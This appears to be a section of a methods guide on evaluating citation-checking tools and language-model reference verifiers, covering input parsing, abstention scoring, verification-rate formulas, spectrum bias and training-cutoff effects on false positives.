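HALLMARK passes each reference to the verifier as a bibliographic record with its fields already separated, but conference organisers usually start with a PDF. Li and colleagues tested several verifiers, including their own, CiteTracer, on both kinds of input. The rates below are calculated from their counts, with only "hallucinated" verdicts treated as flags.

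| Verifier | Faulty caught, records | Faulty caught, PDF | Sound wrongly flagged, records | Sound wrongly flagged, PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Hallucinator | 24.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% | 17.1% |
| GPTZero | Not possible | 67.5% | Not possible | 37.2% |

Using PDFs instead of clean records doubled CiteTracer's false-positive rate but mainly lowered GPT-5.5's detection rate. Because the effect differs between verifiers, no fixed correction can make PDF scores comparable with scores from clean records. GPTZero accepts only PDFs, so it can be compared fairly only with other verifiers' PDF results.

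Dropped references can inflate a PDF score. Hallucinator's PDF figures cover only 579 of the 1,015 sound references and 800 of the 1,132 faulty ones, presumably because its parser dropped the rest. If the dropped faulty references count as undetected, its detection rate falls from 26.5% to 18.7%.

A parsing failure can even turn a flag into a pass. The checker that Neralla and colleagues tested uses a language model to extract the fields, then scores how closely each one matches the nearest real paper, from 0 to 100:

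score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the model extracts no authors, the title's score takes the place of the authors' score. Suppose an invented reference scores 95 for its title, 0 for its authors and 10 for its venue:

- authors extracted: 57 + 0 + 1.5 = 58.5, "likely hallucinated"
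- authors not extracted: 57 + 23.75 + 1.5 = 82.25, "verified"

In their test, 22 of 100 references had no author score. The extraction also varies from run to run, so the same reference can receive different verdicts.

Evaluators can separate parsing from checking by running two tests. They can give every verifier the same clean records to compare checking alone, then the same PDFs to compare the complete systems. The PDF test should count every reference, including those the parser missed.

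### How abstentions can reverse a ranking

Suppose two verifiers check 50 faulty and 50 sound references. Verifier A flags 30 of the faulty references, marks 2 as verified and answers "uncertain" for 18. It flags 2 of the sound references, marks 44 as verified and answers "uncertain" for 4. Verifier B never answers "uncertain", and it flags 42 faulty references and 5 sound ones.

| Scoring rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
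|---|---|---|---|
| A, abstentions excluded | 93.8% | 4.3% | 94.9% |
| A, abstentions count as sound | 60.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| A, abstentions count as faulty | 96.0% | 12.0% | 92.0% |
| B, any rule | 84.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |

A is more accurate under two of the rules, and B is more accurate under the third. The ranking also reverses in HALLMARK, where Sonnet 4.6 is slightly ahead of bibtex-updater under one rule and clearly behind under the other two. Sonnet 4.6 abstains on only about 2% of references, so its F1 is about 0.89 under all three rules. The F1 of bibtex-updater is 0.88 if its abstentions count as sound, 0.94 if they count as faulty and 0.97 if they are left out.

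Verdicts such as "partial" raise the same problem. Neralla and colleagues tested their checker on 100 fabricated references and got 66 "likely hallucinated" verdicts, 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". They report a detection rate of 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if it does not. The test included no sound references, so it can't show how many false alarms counting "partial" as a flag would cause.

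CiteTracer labelled every natural fabrication that Li and colleagues collected either "hallucinated" or "potential". Counting "potential" as a flag raises the detection rate from 97.1% to 100%, but also raises the false-positive rate on the clean records in their edited set from 3.3% to 5.7%.

Evaluators should apply all three rules to every verifier and publish the results side by side. They should count failed calls separately from "uncertain" verdicts, because a failed call gives no verdict. In one HALLMARK run, 180 of DeepSeek-R1's 831 calls failed and were recorded as "uncertain". Its detection rate was 80.9% when the failed calls were excluded and 64.4% when they were counted as "verified". In another run, the calls for all 148 faulty references failed, so that run had no usable detection rate.

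Failures can also cluster by subject. A provider's safety filter blocked the answers of both Anthropic models on the same 5 of 152 sound biomedical references, all about virology or immunology. An evaluator who tested only computer-science papers would have missed this.

A complete set of verdicts doesn't prove that the verifier worked. A stored result for HaRC, another reference checker, has verdicts for all 1,119 references, but HaRC checked none of them because Google Scholar blocked its searches. A simple pre-check in the test software produced every verdict. Kim and colleagues noticed this and left HaRC out of their comparison.

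### When a tool and its test have the same authors

Developers who build both a verifier and its benchmark can unintentionally give the verifier an advantage, because they tend to test for the errors they designed it to catch. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that HALLMARK's categories partly mirror the checks in bibtex-updater, so they leave the tool out of their main ranking. Its results on the ChatGPT-written references, which came from other researchers, are somewhat reassuring. It caught 92.9% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the sound ones.

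Li and colleagues also built both the tool, CiteTracer, and the benchmark used to test it. CiteTracer's instructions for "potential" (uncertain) cases include the benchmark's rules, such as which four fields may lack evidence. On the main test, CiteTracer had an F1 of 95.8% for this class and GPT-5.5 had 43.8%. On 1,000 biomedical references made with the same categories and editing methods, the figures were 94.2% and 92.8%. Li and colleagues don't explain why the gap nearly disappeared, so the main test is weak evidence that CiteTracer has a large advantage on these cases.

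When the same people develop a tool and its test, that is a reason to look for outside confirmation, though it doesn't invalidate the result. Ideally, someone else chooses the test references and runs a version of the tool that its developers can no longer change. If that isn't possible, the developers can at least test on data collected by others and publish the tool's verdict on every reference.

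### What to fix and record

Cost belongs in the comparison because agents make more calls than single prompts. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 references costs $1.55 with GPT-5.1 alone and $5.61 with database lookups. For Sonnet 4.6, the estimate rises from $3.00 to $13.25 when the model can call bibtex-updater. Readers need both figures to decide whether a more expensive system is worth using.

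Even careful teams can omit details that others need to repeat a run. Only 3 of HALLMARK's 42 released result files identify the exact version of the test data and the time of the run, and none records the tool's version. The evaluator should fix the following conditions before the first run and publish them with the scores.

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings, answer limit and dates of the run |
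| Prompt | Full text, number of versions tried and data used for tuning |
| Tools | Versions, databases, type of access, maximum calls, and rules for empty and failed searches |
| Input | Clean records or PDFs, parser version and number of references missed |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs and the spread of their scores |
| Verdicts | Result for each reference, with abstentions, failed calls and unreadable answers kept separate |
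| Cost | Money and time per reference, including retries |
| People | Who built the tool, who built the test and who ran it |

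## What a verification rate shows and what it hides

The verification rate is the share of items the verifier marks as verified. It is the quickest figure to get from a finished run because it needs no reference labels. But it depends on both faults in the documents and the verifier's own mistakes, and the two can't be separated using the rate alone.

### Taking the rate apart

Consider a verifier that never abstains. Every item it marks as verified is either a sound item that it rightly passed or a faulty item that it missed. Let V be the verification rate, p the prevalence, f the false-positive rate and d the detection rate. Sound items make up 1 − p of the collection, and the verifier passes 1 − f of them. Faulty items make up p, and it passes 1 − d of those. Therefore:

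V = (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − d)

In the earlier example of 1,000 references, the formula gives 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.933, which matches the 933 verified references. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the classical misclassification relationship and uses it to derive an estimate of prevalence that goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

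Multiplying out the brackets gives a shorter form:

V = 1 − f − p × (d − f)

On a collection without faults, the rate is 1 − f. Each percentage point increase in the share of faulty items lowers the rate by d − f points, which is at most one. If a verifier flags faulty and sound items equally often, d − f is zero and the rate does not depend on how many items are faulty. For example, a program that flagged 8% of references at random would average 92% on both a flawless reference list and one whose references were all invented.

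### Three ways to get 92%

Even verifiers that look at the references can reach the same rate in very different situations. Each row below describes a collection of 1,000 references.

| Situation | Faulty | Faulty and caught | Faulty and missed | Sound but flagged | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% faulty, all caught | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 920 |
| 10% faulty, 80% caught | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 920 |
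| Nothing faulty, 8% wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 920 |

The reviewer receives 80 flags in all three cases. Every flag is right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. The 92% figure matches the verifier's accuracy only in the third case, since accuracy is 100% and 98% in the first two. It matches the share of sound references only in the first case.

The verifier's two kinds of mistake can also cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for AI judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In one example, a judge catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 25% of the answers are wrong, the judge approves 75%, which matches the true share of right answers. If half are wrong, it approves 60%, ten points too many. If 10% are wrong, it approves 84%, six points too few. The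 judge's approval rate is therefore too high for poor work and too low for good work.

### Why a higher rate is not a better verifier

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five reference checkers on the same 104 references. A manual check found 71 of the references sound and 33 faulty. The verification rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Verification rate | Faulty references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged | Faulty references among those verified |
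|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 63.5% | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 15 of 66 |
| Hallucinator | 45.2% | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 4 of 47 |
| CheckIfExist | 37.5% | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 2 of 39 |
| RefChecker | 34.6% | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 1 of 36 |
| HalRef | 26.0% | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 9 of 27 |

A perfect verifier would have verified 68.3% of the references, the share that are sound. HalluCiteChecker has the closest rate, but it missed nearly half of the faulty references, and almost a quarter of those it verified are faulty. A "verified" mark from RefChecker is much more trustworthy, even though RefChecker's rate is 29 points lower. A low rate doesn't make a tool's marks trustworthy either. HalRef has the lowest rate, and a third of the references it verified are faulty.

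HalRef also flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones (74.6% against 72.7%). At those rates, it would verify between 25% and 27% of the references in any collection, so its verification rate contains almost no information about the documents.

These results are weak evidence about which tool is best, because the references came from only three documents and the tools received them in different formats. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the style of one group of conferences, which may explain some of its false alarms.

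When most references in a collection are sound, a very crude check can have the highest verification rate. The simplest method that Kim and colleagues tested, which only checks whether a reference's DOI works, caught 21.8% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of sound ones. In the September run, Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. If 2% of references are faulty, the formula gives a verification rate of about 95% for the DOI check and 82% for Sonnet 4.6, leaving aside the few cases where the model abstained. A program that approved every reference would have a rate of 100%. Choosing between the two tools by verification rate would therefore favor the DOI check, even though it misses nearly four out of five faulty references.

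### Adding abstentions

If the verifier can answer "uncertain", the formula needs two more terms. Let u be the share of sound items that get this answer and w the share of faulty items that do. The rates d and f still count flags as a share of all faulty and all sound items:

V = (1 − p) × (1 − f − u) + p × (1 − d − w)

The cautious verifier described earlier answered "uncertain" for 44 of the 1,000 references. It had previously flagged 24 of these and verified 20. Only the 20 lower the verification rate, from 93.3% to 91.3%, because the flagged references were never counted as verified.

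The rate also depends on how the developer counts abstentions. For the cautious verifier, it is 91.3% if the denominator includes all 1,000 references, 95.5% if the denominator excludes the 44 uncertain ones, and 95.7% if those 44 count as verified. The range is much wider for a verifier that abstains often. For bibtex-updater, Kim and colleagues' published figures imply rates of roughly 40%, 46% and 53%, respectively, on the same 1,119 references. A verification rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the coverage and the counting rule.

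### The 17% phantom rate

İlter's audit of AI survey papers shows how badly such a rate can mislead. Its first version, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), appeared in January and covered 5,514 citations extracted from 50 surveys on large language models and generative AI.

The software first looked for a DOI or arXiv number and tested whether it worked. Before searching by title, it labeled a citation "unknown" if fewer than one character in ten was a space, because PDF extraction sometimes runs words together. For the remaining citations without a working identifier, it searched two databases and measured how similar the best matching title was. It labeled a citation "valid" if the similarity was at least 85%, "sloppy" if it was 50% to 85%, and "phantom" if it was lower.

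| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2,259 | 41.0% |
| Sloppy | 536 | 9.7% |
| Unknown | 1,780 | 32.3% |
| Phantom | 939 | 17.0% |

The verification rate for this audit could be 41% (valid only), 51% (valid and sloppy), 75% (valid and sloppy, with the unknowns excluded from the total) or 83% (valid, sloppy and unknown), depending on the counting rule.

İlter attributed 737 of the 939 phantoms (78.5%) to faults in the software's text extraction, yet presented the 17.0% phantom rate as a measure of decay in the literature. Another 154 (16.4%) had a DOI that led nowhere, and in at least 29 of those the extraction had probably cut a valid DOI short. İlter classed only 48 (5.1%) as pure fabrications, which is 0.9% of all the citations.

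İlter then drew further conclusions from the 17%. The true rate was probably higher, İlter argued, because some of the unknowns might not exist either. If 30% of them did not exist, the rate would be 26.7%. İlter also calculated that if each generation of papers drew its citations from the one before, half of the valid citations would be lost in 3.7 generations. The phantom rate had barely changed over 16 months, which İlter interpreted as a stable level of decay.

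As described earlier, İlter's second audit cleared all 939 phantoms and put the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%. İlter then changed the paper's title to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

The first audit therefore closely matched the third row of the 92% table, with almost no faults and many false alarms. If only fabricated references count as faulty, the 17% was the software's false-positive rate. The steady trend also fits this explanation, because a constant software fault would produce the same flat line as constant decay. The adjustment for unknowns moved the estimate further from the truth because it allowed for missed fabrications but not for false alarms.

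### Averaging over references or over papers

The average rate for an audit of several papers can be either the total number of verified references divided by the total number of references, or the average of the papers' individual rates. The three documents that Badalova and Mayr used show the difference. The last column shows the rate that a perfect verifier would report.

| Document | References | Sound | Rate |
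|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 73.3% |
| Third | 65 | 39 | 60.0% |

Over references, the rate is 71 ÷ 104 = 68.3%. Over papers, it is (87.5 + 73.3 + 60.0) ÷ 3 = 73.6%. The first figure is lower because the third document has the most references and the lowest rate. In general:

rate over references = rate over papers + (covariance of rate and list length ÷ average list length)

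The covariance is negative if longer lists tend to have lower rates, and zero if length and rate are unrelated. When it is zero, the two averages are equal, a result that van Zyl (2013) credits to Egghe in *A simulation study to check the accuracy of approximating averages of ratios*. Van Zyl found no significant difference between the two averages in realistic citation data, but that finding gives little assurance for an audit of a few documents where one list is much longer than the rest.

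Janse van Rensburg audited six such documents, mostly student work, and reports an average verification rate of 76.8% without saying whether the average is over references or documents. The difference matters because one doctoral thesis contains 916 of the 1,369 references, which gives it 67% of the weight in an average over references but only 17% in an average over documents. Suppose the 76.8% is an average over documents and the other five documents had the same rate as each other. The rate over all references would then be about 67% if the thesis had a rate of 60%, and about 88% if the thesis had a rate of 95%. The 91.7% reported for published papers has the same ambiguity.

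Evaluators can average the verification rate over papers to describe a typical paper, or over references to describe a typical reference. They can report both, along with the number of references in each paper. They should also say how many papers yielded no references, since those papers have no rate and can drop out of the average unnoticed.

Neither average gives the share of papers with at least one fault. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 739 invalid citations among 2.2 million, about 0.03%, but found them in 1.07% of papers.

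### Estimating workload

The verification rate is a good guide to how much checking people will have to do. A reviewer has to open every reference that the verifier does not verify, whether or not the flag turns out to be right:

references to check by hand = number of references × (1 − V)

The software that Xu and colleagues used flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million citations, a verification rate of about 99.9%. Sixteen people still needed about a month to check the flags. A rate of 92% would have produced 176,000 flags, and the same team would have needed nearly six years to check them at the same pace.

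Conferences usually need to know how many papers will require attention. If each paper has 40 references, flags are independent and the verification rate is V, the share of papers with at least one flag is 1 − V⁴⁰. That is 33% when V is 99% and 96% when V is 92%. The true shares will probably be lower, because flags tend to cluster in certain papers. At ICLR, at least three people looked at each paper with flagged references, so the number of human reviews was at least three times the number of flagged papers.

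### Spotting parser failures

An unexpectedly low verification rate is often a sign that the software has misread the references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references and at first failed to match 4.9% of them. Using a language model to remove entries that were not academic works lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again more carefully lowered it to 1.54%. Together, these two corrections to the data processing cut the unmatched share by more than two-thirds.

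Calculating the rate for each document makes such failures easier to find. If one paper has a rate of 40% and similar papers have rates above 95%, the evaluator should check the extracted text before suspecting the authors. Accented letters and other special characters are worth checking first, because they often caused the archive errors that Denny and colleagues found.

The number of references extracted from each paper can also reveal parsing failures. İlter's first version reported an average of 110.3 citations per survey (5,514 citations across all 50 papers). But 16 of the papers had yielded no citations, so the average for the other 34 was about 162. A survey with no references is almost certainly a parsing failure, and a list of counts per paper would have revealed all 16. The 32.3% of citations marked "unknown" were another warning sign.

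### Tracking one system over time

If the same verifier checks similar documents every month, a change in its verification rate can reveal a change in the documents. Suppose the detection rate and false-positive rate stay constant. Subtracting the short formula for one period from the formula for another removes the leading f:

fall in V = rise in p × (d − f)

For example, if d is 90%, f is 1.5% and the verification rate falls by 0.40 points, prevalence has risen by 0.40 ÷ (0.90 − 0.015) = 0.45 points. Under these assumptions, the fall in the rate is never larger than the rise in prevalence, because d − f is at most 1. The later section on correcting a corpus-wide error rate gives formulas for estimating prevalence itself.

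Zhao and colleagues used this approach to estimate how many references in preprints and biomedical papers were invented by language models. The share of references their software couldn't match had been fairly stable until ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so they treated that earlier share as the software's error rate and counted only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 1.91% on the social-science server SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They compared each collection with its own past. This matters because the references came from different kinds of files, so the software's error rate probably differed between collections.

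This method is much more convincing than treating all unmatched references as fabricated, but it depends on the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f staying constant. The false-positive rate could rise if authors began to cite more software pages or very recent preprints, and the detection rate could fall as fabrications spread. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference missing from their main databases if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for cited works that apparently do not exist. As more papers repeat the same invented title, more fabrications could pass this check, and the verification rate could rise even as fabricated references became more common.

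Rerunning a fixed labelled sample would reveal changes in the system or its databases. Evaluators also need to add newly labelled recent references to each run, because a fixed sample would miss changes in error rates on new material.

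## Why high scores on good publications prove little

Most references in good journals are correct and easy to find. Papers from these journals contain few faulty references and few correct ones that look suspicious, so testing a verifier only on them provides little evidence of how it handles either kind. Janse van Rensburg's study of a citation-auditing agent is a useful case because its published totals allow a partial re-analysis.

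### An auditing agent and 30 documents

Janse van Rensburg ran a command-line version of the language model Claude as an agent with access to Semantic Scholar, Google Scholar and Crossref. Its instructions were to assume nothing about a reference and look up every one. It processed a doctoral thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes, about six seconds per reference.

The agent verified 91.7% of the 1,212 references in 24 papers from the publisher PLOS, and Janse van Rensburg puts the false-positive rate for those papers below 0.5%. It verified 76.8% of the 1,369 references in six student and research documents. Those documents may contain more errors or cite more works that the databases lack.

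Across the 30 documents, the agent reported fabricated references, retracted articles, articles in predatory journals (which publish almost anything for a fee) and orphan citations, where the text and the reference list don't match. Some of these findings are useful warnings about references with no bibliographic errors, because an author can cite a retracted article with every detail right.

Anyone can recheck the PLOS results, because Janse van Rensburg released the full audit reports for those papers. The release contains only anonymised summaries for the student work, to protect the students' privacy.

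### What approving everything would score

The problems listed for the PLOS papers add up to between 19 and 30 references, so we can estimate how well a program would do if it approved all 1,212 references without looking at them. For the approximate figures below, we assume that 91.7% is the share of all references, and that the agent did not verify any reference with a listed problem.

| | If 19 references had problems | If 30 did |
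|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of approving everything | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| References the agent did not verify | about 101 | about 101 |
| Unverified references with no listed problem | about 82 | about 71 |
| False-positive rate if all of those were false alarms | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| The agent's accuracy in that case | 93.2% | 94.1% |

The agent's accuracy depends mostly on the 70 to 80 unexplained references. If the agent caught every listed problem and raised fewer than five false alarms, its accuracy was at least 99.7%, one or two points better than approving every reference. If the unexplained references were all false alarms, it did worse than approving every reference. They may instead be abstentions, works that the agent couldn't find and left undecided, which a person would still have to look up.

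Any verifier can be compared with this baseline. Using the earlier symbols (p for prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate), a verifier that never abstains is more accurate than approving everything only if it catches more faulty references than it wrongly flags sound ones:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

When 2% of references are faulty and a verifier catches 90% of them, its false-positive rate has to be below 1.8% for it to be more accurate than approving every reference. In published papers, the limit can be far lower. An audit of biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz found 4,046 fabricated citations among 97.1 million references, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Approving all of them would be 99.996% accurate. A verifier that caught every fabrication would be less accurate than that if it wrongly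 flagged more than one sound reference in 24,000.

Approving everything catches no faults, so a verifier's detection rate has to accompany any such comparison. The PLOS test can't supply a useful one.

### Too few faults to measure detection

Only three to five of the listed problems were fabricated references, so an agent could catch every fabrication in the 24 papers and still miss many elsewhere. A verifier that catches just 29% of fabrications would catch three out of three about one time in 40, and one that catches 48% would catch five out of five about as often. These percentages are therefore the approximate 95% lower bounds on the agent's detection rate if it caught all three or all five. A later section explains how to calculate such bounds.

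We can only assume that the agent caught every fabrication, because nobody independently searched the verified references for any it had missed. The test therefore has the verification bias described earlier.

Outside figures suggest that both kinds of mistake are possible. Janse van Rensburg cites research that found errors in 20% of citations. At that rate, the PLOS papers would have about 240 faulty references, at least eight times the number listed. The papers may be unusually clean, the agent may have counted only serious problems, or it may have missed most of the errors.

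The fabrications, on the other hand, are surprisingly numerous. At the rate in the Topaz audit, 1,212 references would contain about 0.05 fabrications on average. Fabrications cluster within papers, so it is fairer to compare the number of affected papers. The audit found fabrications in one paper in 890 overall, and in one in 277 in early 2026. Even at the 2026 rate, 24 papers picked at random would have only about an 8% chance of including an affected one.

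Part of this gap could come from differences in definition. In their comparison of the two large audits, Badalova and Mayr note that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so their count omits fabricated references that have neither. The agent may also have wrongly judged some references to be fabricated. A librarian could check this in an afternoon by searching for three to five works.

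The PLOS test is still a reasonable first check for false alarms on tidy documents. It covers more than a thousand sound references, enough to measure how often the agent wrongly flags them, once someone has explained the 70 to 80 doubtful cases. A verifier that flagged a third of them would be unusable on most other collections too, and its developer would learn this with little effort. The test also shows that an agent can work through a very long reference list and find real mistakes in it.

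### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. The women there are either clearly pregnant patients or friends and relatives who almost certainly are not pregnant. The test would do worse in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

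They explain the effect using diabetes, which a person has if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A laboratory reading always has some error, which hardly matters for someone whose true level is 5 or 12 but can easily change the diagnosis for someone at 6.9 or 7.1. A test's error rates therefore depend on how many people in the study are close to the threshold.

The simulations assume that 20% of people have the disease. If everyone's values form a single bell curve, the test catches 85% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If the sick and the healthy form two well-separated groups, it catches 98% and wrongly flags 1%. Such separation is typical of case-control studies, in which researchers recruit patients in one place and healthy people in another.

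Real data show the same pattern. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) studied a dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before seeing any result, the clinicians estimated how likely each patient was to have an infection. The laboratory then ran the dipstick and a culture, which served as the reference label. The dipstick caught 92% of infections in patients whom the clinicians thought more likely than not to be infected, but only 56% in the others. The second figure is very imprecise (95% interval 3% to 79%), so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

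Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 accuracy studies, comparing case-control studies with studies that recruit everyone from one population. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that the case-control studies overstated performance threefold, because their patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and their controls the healthiest of the healthy. The threefold figure refers to an odds ratio, and tripling that ratio takes a test from 80% sensitivity and specificity to only about 87% for each.

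References have no single measurement like glucose, but some are much closer to the borderline than others. A reference with an invented title and a dead DOI is easy to identify as fabricated. A reference to a real paper with one co-author swapped is harder to catch. Among sound references, a journal article with a DOI is easy to confirm, but a real workshop paper that no database lists looks much like a fabrication.

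The PLOS test avoids the case-control problem, since its faulty and sound references come from the same papers. Its weakness is that it samples only published papers, which have already been through peer review and production. Those steps probably remove many mistakes and fill in missing details, which makes false alarms rarer. They could also make the remaining faults harder to catch, because any fabrication still there has got past several readers. Results on published papers therefore don't necessarily overstate how well an agent detects faults, even if they overstate how well it avoids false alarms.

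The earlier results for Hallucinator suggest that its false-positive rate can depend heavily on the documents it checks. The rate was 3.0% on clean records from Li and colleagues, 17.1% on their PDFs and 39% on the three documents that Badalova and Mayr used. A developer who had seen only the first figure would not have expected the third. The versions and settings may have differed between the two studies, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

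*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs, disease prevalence and disease severity all affect measured accuracy, generally sensitivity more than specificity. With reference checkers, however, the largest known changes are in false positives, and the clearest evidence comes from papers new to the model.

### Familiar papers and new ones

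A language model's training data end at a cutoff date, so they don't cover papers published later, and without search the model can't look them up. To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues added a split to HALLMARK of 148 faulty references and the 300 sound ones from 2024 and 2025 mentioned earlier. They took the sound references from six large machine-learning conferences, much like those in the main test, so the two sets differ mainly in date.

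The cutoffs below marked "by" are inferred upper limits, and the rates leave out abstentions.

| Model | Training cutoff | Sound wrongly flagged, 2021–2023 | Sound wrongly flagged, 2024–2025 | Faulty caught, 2021–2023 | Faulty caught, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | by August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 83.7% | 95.8% |
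| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 47.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% | 86.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% | 76.7% | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 78.1% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 75.2% | 71.6% |

Six of these eight models wrongly flagged far more of the newer references. They also caught more of the faulty ones, but only because they flagged more references overall. A developer who tested Llama 4 Maverick on faulty references alone would think it had improved by 32 points.

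GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 56.2% of papers from 2024 and 99.3% of papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is 11 months later, wrongly flagged 28.0% and 56.8%. This fits the idea that models flag what they don't recognise. But the 2024 papers all predate GPT-5.4's cutoff, so a model may not recognise a paper even if it came out before the cutoff.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 held steady, and there are at least three possible reasons.

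Memory is the simplest explanation for the two models' low false-positive rates. Both have late training cutoffs, and the sound references come from DBLP, a public database of computer-science papers that may well be in their training data. If the models had simply memorised these papers, their false-positive rates would rise on the next year's papers, as the other models' rates did.

The two models may instead be better calibrated, meaning they don't assume an unfamiliar paper is fake. Kim and colleagues tested this on 150 of the sound references. They gave each model only the title and year and asked for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as "recalled" if the model's list of surnames overlapped with the real one by at least half.

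| Model | Papers recalled | Accepted as sound when recalled | Accepted as sound when not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | – | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 29% | 91% | 84% |

Opus 4.7 accepted most of the papers it could not recall, which Kim and colleagues interpret as calibration. Sonnet 4.6 depended more on recall, though it often answered "uncertain" instead of flagging an unfamiliar paper. The evidence for calibration is suggestive at best, because a model might recognise a title without being able to list the authors. A lenient model would also accept most papers it could not recall. Opus 4.7 caught 71.6% of the 148 faulty references, which counts against leniency, but some of the 148 can be detected without knowing the paper. For example, 21 have a publication date in the future.

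Differences in how companies train their models could also explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash share a vendor and a cutoff, but Flash wrongly flagged more than twice as many new papers. Qwen3-235B wrongly flagged four in five despite a fairly late cutoff. Kim and colleagues found that one model from a third company, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also less prone to this error. In a sample of 300 recent references, both sound and faulty, it wrongly flagged 36% of the sound ones, compared with 93% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Sonnet 4.6. They never gave it the recall test, so memory could explain its result too.

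The 29% for Sonnet 4.6 is well above the 12.0% in the first table. In another run, on the same references as the 12.0%, its rate on recent papers was 18.6%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the sample and the hosted model changed between some of these runs. But the finding that the two Anthropic models held steady comes from a single session in May 2026 and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

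Telling a model about its cutoff has limited benefit. Kim and colleagues added a note to the prompt asking the model to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be too new or if it could not recall the paper with confidence. GPT-5.1 then stopped flagging sound new papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new references and 53% of the old ones. Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 49% and 9%, and its false-positive rate fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers hardly changed, and it still wrongly flagged 47% of the new papers.

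An agent that searches databases, like the one Janse van Rensburg tested, depends less on memory, but it can still fail to find very recent works because the databases have gaps. The false-positive rate from the PLOS papers may therefore not hold for a manuscript that cites last month's preprints.

### A test with harder documents and known faults

A small change would have made the PLOS test much more informative, without requiring different documents. Introducing errors into 100 of the 1,212 references before the run would have given the evaluator at least 100 known faults for measuring detection, and approving everything would have scored about 90% instead of 98%.

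The larger improvement is to add other kinds of documents. Medical researchers recommend this too: *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* asks for separate results for each clinical subgroup, so that doctors can judge whether the figures apply to their own patients. For references, four factors seem most important:

- the quality of the document, from published articles to first submissions and student theses
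- the field, because databases cover some subjects much better than others
- the language of the cited work
- the date of the cited work, relative to both the model's training cutoff and the day of the run

Two levels of each factor would give 16 combinations, or strata. With 450 sound and 50 faulty references in each, the evaluator would need 8,000 labelled references. Starting from one easy stratum and changing one factor at a time needs only five strata and 2,500 references. This smaller design doesn't test combined difficulties, such as a new paper in Korean, so it is worth adding any combination that will be common in use.

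Each stratum should have the same mix of injected errors. Otherwise, a lower detection rate for theses might only mean that the theses had subtler errors. The invented figures below illustrate possible results for a verifier that looks excellent on good publications.

| Stratum | Faulty caught (of 50) | Sound wrongly flagged (of 450) | Accuracy | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles in English, older cited works | 46 | 9 | 97.4% | 90.0% |
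| Student theses | 44 | 54 | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Humanities | 43 | 81 | 82.4% | 90.0% |
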